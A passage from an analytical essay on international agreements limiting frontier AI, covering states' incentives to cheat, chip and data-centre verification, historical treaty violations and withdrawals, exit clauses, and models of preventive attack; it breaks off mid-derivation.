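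The expected value of cheating is 0.54 × 25 − 0.46 × 30 = −0.3, so the state is barely deterred. If the programme took two years, the chance of discovery would rise to 71% and the expected loss to about 14 units. These probabilities exclude discovery after the work is finished, because by then the state may have trained the model and copied it.

In general, a state gains from cheating if the chance of timely discovery is below G/(G + F), where G is the net gain from an undiscovered programme and F is the penalty. Strategic disadvantage can change G, F and the chance of timely discovery.

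| Situation | Added chance of winning | Added risk of catastrophe | Net gain if undiscovered | Penalty | Cheats if chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing state, as above | 40 points | 5 points | 25 | 30 | 45% |
| Smaller programme | 10 points | 2 points | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Permanent inferiority expected | 40 points | 5 points | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Rival thought to be cheating | 45 points | 2 points | 39 | 15 | 72% |

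A small programme is easier to hide but may be too small to overtake anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the scenario's researchers that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a figure of 20.2 million frontier chips from Epoch AI. If 1.5% of those went untracked, a secret project could have about 300,000. That is more than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a frontier model may take to train, but far fewer than the open projects would have. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the plan's claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

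That reassurance depends on the open projects continuing to advance. If an agreement halts them, a small secret programme only has to overtake rivals that have stopped. A strict halt therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit that allows some growth.

A state that expects to remain behind forever has less to lose from punishment for cheating, because the agreement was giving it little. This holds only if the penalty is mostly the loss of the agreement's benefits rather than trade sanctions.

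In the last row, the trailing state believes that its rival is already cheating. Complying would give it a 5% chance of winning, while cheating would give it 50%. Cheating would also add less danger, since much of it exists anyway, and the state has less to lose if the agreement collapses, since it is already failing. The belief has the same effect on the state's decision whether it is true or false. Barnett (2026) likewise warns in *The Closing Window* that governments' belief that someone has probably subverted chip monitoring could by itself undermine verification.

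### Hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposal would detect violations sooner by building the monitoring into AI chips. The device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed without revealing everything else, or stop the chip from running forbidden work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement that relied on such chips.

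Their model gives continued cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. *U* is the value of winning, *p* is the chance that a resumed race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable when

U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning to gain from defecting. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a state certain to win would not gain from defecting. The paper gives the threshold for this risk as 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of winning, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33% rather than 67% when *U* is 1.5.

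*q* depends on how quickly cheating is detected. If detection is fast, the victim restarts quickly and *q* stays near one half, but slow detection lets the cheater build a lead.

This model assumes both blocs start even, so it has to be adjusted for a trailing state. If continued cooperation is worth only 0.5 to that state, a 37% chance of winning is enough to make it defect. But it would restart the race from behind, so its chance of winning if it is caught quickly may be well below one half. Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe may understate the temptation to defect.

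An agreement may last longer if both sides can leave it easily. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they are doing, so any state could stop complying at any time. Its rival could do the same as soon as it found out, which would keep the first mover's lead short. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce the limits, so a state that secretly defeated the mechanism could race ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back.

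The argument reverses if a few hours of unrestricted computing could produce a decisive advantage, because nobody could respond in time. Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible at present. Easy exit would also leave both sides with many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race. A trailing state has a further reason to hesitate, because the ability to restart at once would benefit the leader more if the leader owns most of the chips.

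A leader would prefer that the chips guarantee only that its AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, because it could then keep advancing. Aarne and Petrie point out that a laggard that accepts this could be at a massive disadvantage by the time an unforeseen technology threatens it. The laggard may therefore use its remaining leverage early to demand limits that preserve the balance of power. In terms of their model, a guarantee that lets the gap grow makes cooperation less valuable to the laggard each year and cheating more attractive.

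According to Barnett, existing monitoring mechanisms need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand attacks by states. Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals develop it jointly, or that each bloc supply its own version of critical components so that neither has to rely on the other's.

### When proof of compliance exposes weakness

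If detection deters cheating, rivals could in principle inspect each other until cheating no longer paid. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often do not. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. An agreement without inspections holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the effort if it does not succeed in that period. *S* is the total benefit of the agreement, *G* is the cheater's gain from success compared with being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

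The faster a state can arm, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating, and the effect is large. With δ at 0.95, *S* at 4, *G* at 12 and *k* at 0.2, deterring an effort with a 10% chance of success per period requires a detection chance of about 16%. If the chance of success rises to 20% and nothing else changes, the required detection chance is 43%. A trailing state that is only months behind may therefore need closer monitoring than one further behind.

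Inspections can raise τ, but they may also reveal a state's vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did not reveal vulnerabilities, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. When inspections help the inspecting state attack or outbuild its rival, there may be no level of access that is both thorough enough for the inspecting state and safe enough for the inspected one.

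Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships because spies and newspapers could see them under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and the Admiralty warned in 1932 that these might reveal how far British stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Britain wanted to hide its own weakness, which suggests that inspection can be most harmful to a state that is already disadvantaged.

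The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes find ways to detect cheating without exposing military secrets. An early American proposal would have let inspectors into missile facilities anywhere and at any time, but officials in Washington decided that the United States could not safely accept such inspections itself. The eventual arrangement gave inspectors more limited access. At one production site, they used a sensor that could identify departing missiles of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

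Coe and Vaynman's cases span three very different periods, which strengthens their argument, but governments can also use security as an excuse to refuse inspections they dislike for other reasons. How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. No technical expert had calculated either number. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

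### Data centres and model weights

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* argues that when a technology's military and civilian uses closely resemble each other, verifying compliance requires either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories because they are large and use a lot of power, but finding a data centre does not establish what its chips are computing.

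Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check whether a run stayed below a limit, monitors might need data on the number of chips, the connections between them and the work they were doing. They could also learn from this data how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. For a trailing state, the data might reveal that its chips are fewer or less reliable than its rival believed, as well as the efficient methods its developers use to make up for the shortage.

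Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying shares less, leaving its rival more uncertain and inclined to demand more access. Better analytical tools do not necessarily help, because the same AI that detects a violation can extract secrets from innocent records. He therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they have collected. He admits that it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined government.

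Commercial secrets also create resistance to inspections. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concludes that inspections should concentrate on the largest clusters and protect trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that access to the data centres does not expose the military sites.

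Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder to inspect safely because an inspector who could copy them would leave with the programme's finished product. But without access, the other side cannot be sure which models exist or who is running them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights at a few monitored locations with strong protection against insiders.

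Even that would not settle doubts about earlier copies. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary computer drive, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government could destroy a dangerous model and be unable to prove it. A rival in the last row of the table would then have reason to cheat even if no other party had cheated.

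### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and helped bring it into force in 1975. It also expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

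In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

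The Soviet Union was motivated partly by fear of inferiority. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that the country was behind in molecular biology, which had suffered under Stalin's favoured agronomist, Trofim Lysenko. Military work offered a way to catch up. It also brought money and influence to the scientists who recommended it, so they had a personal interest in warning that the country was behind.

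Suspicion of the United States also mattered. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many in the Soviet programme assumed that the American work continued in secret. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. His memoir is good evidence of what he had been told but weaker evidence of what the Politburo believed when it approved the expansion.

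In those years the Soviet Union was reaching nuclear parity with the United States and had large conventional forces in Europe. It lagged in only one science, and the low chance of detection may have mattered as much as that lag. The case supports the claim that suspicion and a narrow technological lag can contribute to cheating, but not the claim that a state must be losing overall before it cheats.

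### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors at the time mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. During the 1980s, Iraq pursued a weapon through undeclared work while inspectors kept visiting its declared facilities. American intelligence also failed to grasp the programme's extent, and Coe and Vaynman judge that Iraq came very close to a weapon before the Gulf War. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN gave them much wider powers.

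Israel had a nuclear advantage over Iraq and had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s. But captured records suggest that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb for more than protection. Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), find that he hoped it would deter Israel from using its own, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to recover territory. He also wanted prestige and regional leadership. More reassurance about Israel might have reduced the desire for protection while leaving the other motives.

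Iraq's record shows that a state's response to inspections does not prove whether it is cheating. Before 1991, Iraq accepted limited inspections while cheating. By 1996 it had suspended its prohibited programmes, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it continued to obstruct the more intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

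Historians know about one of these programmes because a scientist defected, and about the other because the country running it lost a war. Other governments may have cheated without being caught, or considered cheating and decided against it, so we cannot infer from these two cases how often disadvantage leads to cheating.

### How cheaper training affects detection

According to an estimate in MIRI's draft, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, but Barnett cites other estimates as high as 60. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, while at the higher rate a single chip would be enough. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say with confidence how long an agreement based on counting chips would work.

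Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding undeclared existing ones. They argue that finding undeclared chips will fail first as the relevant facilities shrink, because smaller sites are much more numerous and harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips should remain feasible for longer, since only a few companies can make them. If it works, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten consider technical feasibility but not political and legal obstacles.

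An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify than a late one, but it would also need to slow the research that makes training cheaper. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, ranked by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks. Many AI researchers publish their results and move between employers, and governments would have to decide which of their work was dangerous.

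Cheaper training can also lead a previously deterred state to cheat. In the worked example, suppose the monthly chance of discovery falls from 5% to 2%. The cumulative chance over 12 months then falls from 46% to 22%, and cheating goes from a loss of 0.3 units to a gain of 13, although the state is no further behind and no more ambitious. The parties could respond by lowering the limit and monitoring smaller sites, but they would have to open more of their economies and armed forces to inspection.

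## Why states withdraw from arms limits

A state that withdraws usually has to announce its plans months in advance, so it gives up the secrecy that cheating depends on. In return, it no longer has to hide what it builds. The table compares four withdrawals by what had changed since each state signed.

| Exit | Position of the leaver | What had changed since it signed | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|
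| Japan from the Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | Weaker than the United States and Britain | Opponents of the treaty ran the navy, Japan had seized Manchuria, and the United States was building up to its limits | Two years |
| North Korea from the NPT, 2003 | Far weaker than the United States | The Soviet Union had collapsed, and inspectors had found signs of cheating | Three months |
| United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | Stronger than Russia | The Soviet Union had collapsed, and states outside the treaty were developing missiles | Six months |
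| United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019 | Stronger than Russia and China | Russia had broken the treaty, and China had built missiles outside it | Six months |

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the United States proposed that the great powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many they already had, and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio, which was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000 tons.

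Japanese planners wanted a fleet 70% the size of the American one instead of 60%. They assumed a fleet attacking across the Pacific would have to be at least 50% larger than the one defending. The American fleet would be 67% larger than Japan's at a 60% ratio but only 43% larger at 70%, which Japan might hold off.

Japan accepted the 60% ratio because it got valuable concessions in return. Roger Dingman, in a history of the naval treaties for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, demanded a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands. The freeze meant that an American fleet would reach Japanese waters without forward bases to resupply it, which partly made up for the lower ratio. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap. Without a treaty, Japan would have faced a race against a much richer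 country whose Congress had recently approved the largest naval program in its history. Japan's navy was already consuming about a third of the national budget, so Japan could easily have ended up below 60%.

Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to Navy Minister Kato, considered the outcome a defeat and declared that war with America had begun that day. The navy minister became prime minister and built a faction that supported the treaty, but he died in 1923. Kato Kanji led the opposing faction, which insisted on a 70% ratio.

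The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in building them. At the London conference of 1930, an American senator and a Japanese ambassador worked out a compromise. Japan would get 69.75% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States would delay finishing its heavy cruisers, so Japan's actual ratio would be 72.2% in 1935 and fall after that.

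Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, argued that Japan's honor and safety both required 70%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that refusing could start an arms race Japan could not win. The American delegation hinted that it would sign with Britain alone if Japan held out. Hamaguchi appealed to the emperor, who asked for a treaty, and the admirals gave way. Their supporters then accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's command of the navy. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died the following year.

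The treaty's supporters never recovered. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced leading supporters of the treaty into retirement. In 1934, Congress authorized more than a hundred new ships over eight years to bring the American fleet up to its treaty limits.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. Article 23 let any member end the treaty with two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936, and Japan acted two days before the deadline for ending it on that date. According to the Waikato Times' *WASHINGTON TREATY* (1934), senior officers in Tokyo had joyfully radioed the decision to their squadrons. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador in Washington explained that Japan rejected the ratio system but wanted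 a new agreement. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but they had refused. At the next conference in London, it demanded a "common upper limit", meaning parity with the United States and Britain, and its delegates walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

### Need, status and faction

The Japanese government explained its withdrawal by arguing that the naval ratios no longer protected the country and complaining that an inferior ratio hurt national prestige, according to its statement as printed in the newspaper report *FULL SECURITY*. Ambassador Saito offered to scrap half the Japanese navy in return for a common limit, according to *JAPAN TO ACT*, another newspaper report of the time.

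Japan's offer to give up half its fleet for equality suggests that it cared a great deal about status, but the offer also made military sense. If the American fleet is 100 and the Japanese fleet 60, a common limit of 30 would require Japan to give up 30 and the United States 70. The United States also had to defend two oceans, so equal totals would have made Japan the stronger power in the western Pacific. We therefore can't tell from the offer which motive mattered more.

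Japanese governments accepted a limit of 60% of American capital-ship tonnage in 1922 and left it in place in 1930. By 1934, when Japan decided to withdraw, the navy had new leaders but the ratio was unchanged. American shipbuilding had also begun to worry Tokyo, although it stayed within the limits Japan had accepted. Congress had been slow to fund those ships before 1934, and Japanese admirals may have doubted that the United States would ever use its full industrial strength. That would have been a strategic reason to leave, but it turned out to be a bad one. By 1941, with no treaty in force, Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink to about half the American total in 1943 and 30% in 1944, which was half the ratio they had found humiliating.

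Factional politics therefore best explains why Japan left when it did, and status explains why the faction's campaign worked. The ratio expressed Japan's inferiority in a form any newspaper reader could understand. The admirals also compared it with the 70% they felt entitled to, rather than with what Japan would have had in an unlimited race. That kind of comparison makes a gamble attractive. Dingman puts some of the blame on American and British leaders, who no longer thought the treaties essential and had other plans ready if talks failed.

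Japan's exit suggests that proportional caps on AI may not last. A Chinese government might accept a lower compute limit than the American one because it thought an open race would be worse, but a later government could reject the same limit even if China had not fallen further behind.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was still its patron. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talks. A 1994 deal froze the North's plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. In January 2003, North Korea revived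 its old notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day for the withdrawal to take effect.

North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that many countries still do not recognize its withdrawal. Many other members are weak and some have powerful enemies, so disadvantage alone does not explain why North Korea left. It had also been cheating, and once inspectors had found evidence of this, membership offered it little except more inspections.

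The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the crippling sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a state that leaves an AI agreement. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions under the UN Charter's enforcement powers only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than three years after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sanctions may have discouraged other states, but they did not stop North Korea from building more weapons. A similar delay would be too long for an AI agreement if a state that left needed only months to reach a dangerous capability.

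### Two American exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the Soviet Union it had been written to restrain no longer existed.

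A strong state can lose little in the short run by leaving a treaty and still provoke a reaction years later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had suited two roughly equal rivals, but by 2001 Russia was too poor to compete in missile defenses, so the United States expected to lose little by leaving. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade American defenses and described them as a response to the ABM withdrawal.

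The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and NATO backed the charge in 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left in August. It formally justified leaving by citing the Russian violation, but President Trump had also complained that China was free to build such missiles. The head of US forces in the Pacific had testified that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

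The United States had two valid complaints about the INF Treaty, that Russia was violating it and that China was not bound by it. Russian compliance would have resolved only the first, and China had no interest in joining a treaty that would have banned most of its missiles while its rivals relied on ships and aircraft. Later US actions suggest that China mattered a good deal in the decision to withdraw. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of a formerly banned range within weeks of leaving, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia's violation gave it a legal reason to leave and the support of its allies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either.

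In both withdrawals, the United States was ahead of its treaty partner but worried about countries the treaty did not cover. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country could develop frontier AI.

### What the statistics on withdrawal can and cannot show

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. These involved 127 countries but only 90 organizations, 17% of those in existence, according to the political science site Good Authority. Withdrawal has not become more common in recent years. About 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out, and about half of the states that leave eventually return.

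Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. A state whose preferences have drifted from the other members' has trouble changing the rules from inside, so it threatens to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained better postal rates and canceled its exit before the notice period ended. States in relative decline are more likely to leave because their bargaining power is at its peak and will only decline, while rising states have reason to wait until they can demand better terms.

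A 2019 article covered about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. It linked withdrawal to diverging preferences and to contagion, in which one country's exit encourages others, but not to nationalism. Newer work by the same researchers also found no link to nationalism, but it found that contagion is not the norm. Most clusters of exits come from geopolitical turmoil or from one country leaving several organizations at once.

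If AI agreements follow this pattern, the member most likely to withdraw is a leading state whose lead is shrinking, while a trailing state that is catching up can wait. Japan in 1934 partly fits the pattern, since it expected its naval ratio to fall and demanded better terms when it gave notice of withdrawal. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does not fit, because American power was growing relative to Russia's.

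These findings are hard to apply to arms control because the data cover only formal organizations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes all four treaties in the table. Many of the organizations deal with subjects such as timber or tourism, where a country can leave for ten years and come back without much harm. A state that left an AI agreement and trained a far more capable model could rejoin, but it would still know how to build the model. States were no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations. That is mildly encouraging for a strict AI agreement, although states that dislike enforcement may never have joined those organizations.

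*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined exit clauses in 86 international agreements and found that they tended to require longer notice of withdrawal when members had stronger incentives to break their promises. Notice gives the other members time to react, which makes a sudden exit less advantageous. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports a related result from Koremenos's later work. Treaties tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no member may give notice, when the concern is that a government will not keep its own commitment. The Paris climate agreement has both provisions, so a member had to wait three years before it could give notice and another year before its withdrawal took effect.

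*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements that required longer notice before withdrawal. They were also more likely to sign if they had accepted similar exit clauses before. The study used data on 619 agreements, mostly from 2004 to 2014, but few of them had long notice periods. The finding also may not apply to arms limits, because a state waiting to leave an environmental treaty does not usually fear for its survival.

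### Four months to leave

Finke applies this literature to a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that at least one non-signatory has a smaller but real capacity to develop frontier AI.

The cap would last five years, while a new organization proposed relaxation conditions, the tests that must be met before the limit can rise. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and adopted firm limits later. Finke's version would apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

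He postpones the conditions because nobody has a good test yet. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its passing doesn't make AI safe, and developers could spend the intervening years preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict.

The drawback is that a member can end the cap just by refusing to agree. In the earlier example of an equal cap, the trailing state caught up in just over three years. By the talks in year five, the leader would have lost its lead, and the trailing state would have far better odds in a new race than when it signed. Either might prefer to let the agreement lapse.

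Members could also leave earlier if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests, a condition that Finke takes from nuclear treaties. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data center is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. With four months' notice, a member would therefore be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could reach the limit. Only 28% of the agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample have notice periods of four months or less.

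The calculation works if the member spots the construction when it begins and gives notice at once. It also leaves out the other members' need for time to respond to a withdrawal. Suppose the withdrawing state has quietly prepared for a large training run, and the others would need six months to get ready for one. If its exit frees every member from the limits on the same day, four months' notice gives it a two-month head start, while six months' notice gives it none. Ideally, the notice period would be longer than the members need to prepare and shorter than an outsider needs to build, but with these numbers no period meets both conditions.

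Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for every member, but Finke's clause frees only the state that gives notice, four months later. If a rival waits two months to see whether the first state will relent before giving its own notice, it remains bound for two months after the first state is free. Members would therefore have good reason to give notice as soon as anyone else did, even if they would rather stay. Each member also judges for itself what counts as an extraordinary event, so a government could use the clause to leave for reasons that have nothing to do with an outsider.

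Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over the NPT and ABM exits. The Washington treaty is a poor example, since Japan could end it without giving any special reason. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a state leave a treaty with no exit clause if all the other parties consent, if a right to withdraw was intended or implied, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider's approach to the frontier could count as such a change, but negotiators who had discussed his proposal would find it hard to claim they had not foreseen it.

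States can also stop complying with a treaty without leaving it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty has since expired.

### Disarming before leaving

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the same phrase about extraordinary events, to very different effect. The treaty has no end date, and a state must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft's rules on sabotage and military strikes still apply to the state after it leaves.

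Nuclear trade offers a weak precedent for MIRI's article. In 2009, the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to insist on a right to take it back if the buyer left the NPT. MIRI's article would apply to chips that a country had bought outright or made itself.

The two proposals differ because they are based on different assumptions about the danger. If an outsider is catching up, Finke wants members to be able to restart so that they stay ahead. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so it wants members to stop the outsider instead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't sure they could stop an outsider's project. Its article on withdrawal makes no allowance for a government in that position, which would have to surrender its chips just when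 it thought it needed them most.

A government angry or frightened enough to withdraw from an AI agreement is unlikely to dismantle its data centers voluntarily. The remaining members could probably force a small country to comply, but not the United States or China.

### Joining and staying

An easy exit makes joining less risky, but it also makes the agreement less reliable. Suppose staying out is worth 35 units to a state, while membership is worth 50 if the state keeps pace with its rival and 10 if it falls behind. With an easy exit, a state that falls behind can leave and get 30 instead of 10. But its rival can also leave, and would be tempted to when the state is doing well, which would cut the state's payoff from 50 to 15. With a hard exit, like the one in MIRI's proposal, neither state leaves, so the payoffs remain 50 and 10.

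| Terms of exit | State with a 20% chance of falling behind | State with a 50% chance of falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hard exit | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| Easy exit, rival 10% likely to leave | 43.2 | 38.3 |
| Easy exit, rival 30% likely to leave | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Stay out | 35.0 | 35.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate when each effect dominates. If the worried state in the right-hand column expects its rival to stay, it joins an agreement that is easy to leave but rejects one that is hard to leave. Once the rival seems 30% likely to leave, the worried state no longer joins on any terms, and the more confident state prefers an agreement that is hard to leave.

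In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer (2010) treats the difficulty of leaving an agreement as something negotiators can trade, and asks which concessions bring a rising state in. An easy exit could be a low-risk concession to a trailing state that expects to grow stronger, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that rising states tend to wait rather than leave. But the leader could use the same clause, and may be more likely to do so as its lead shrinks.

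Making an agreement harder to leave can also encourage cheating. A government that wants to leave but would lose its chips may stay and secretly break the rules, which gives its rivals no notice. Finke similarly argues that members become more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much.

Members could reduce the need to withdraw by agreeing in advance to raise the cap for everyone if an outsider came close to it. They could then stay ahead of the outsider without any member gaining a head start over the others. But they would first have to agree that the outsider was that close, and a member eager to resume training would have reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

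## Sabotage or attack instead of an agreement

A state that cheats on an agreement or withdraws from it usually wants to advance its own AI, while sabotage and attacks hold back a rival's. An attack is preventive if a government faces no imminent attack but strikes because it expects to be weaker later.

Preventive attacks are puzzling because war destroys things both sides want, so some division of the stakes should leave each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains why rational governments may still fail to agree on such a division. They may hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a bargain to war, but one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

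According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon argues that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

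### When a declining state attacks

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 unit a year, and the winner of a war takes all of them for good. The declining state would win with probability *p* now and *p* − *d* from next year on. War costs it *c* once, and it values a benefit next year at *r* times the same benefit today. One unit a year forever is then worth 1/(1 − *r*), so attacking now is worth

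p/(1 − r) − c.

If the state waits, its rival can concede everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival will concede only what the weakened state could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

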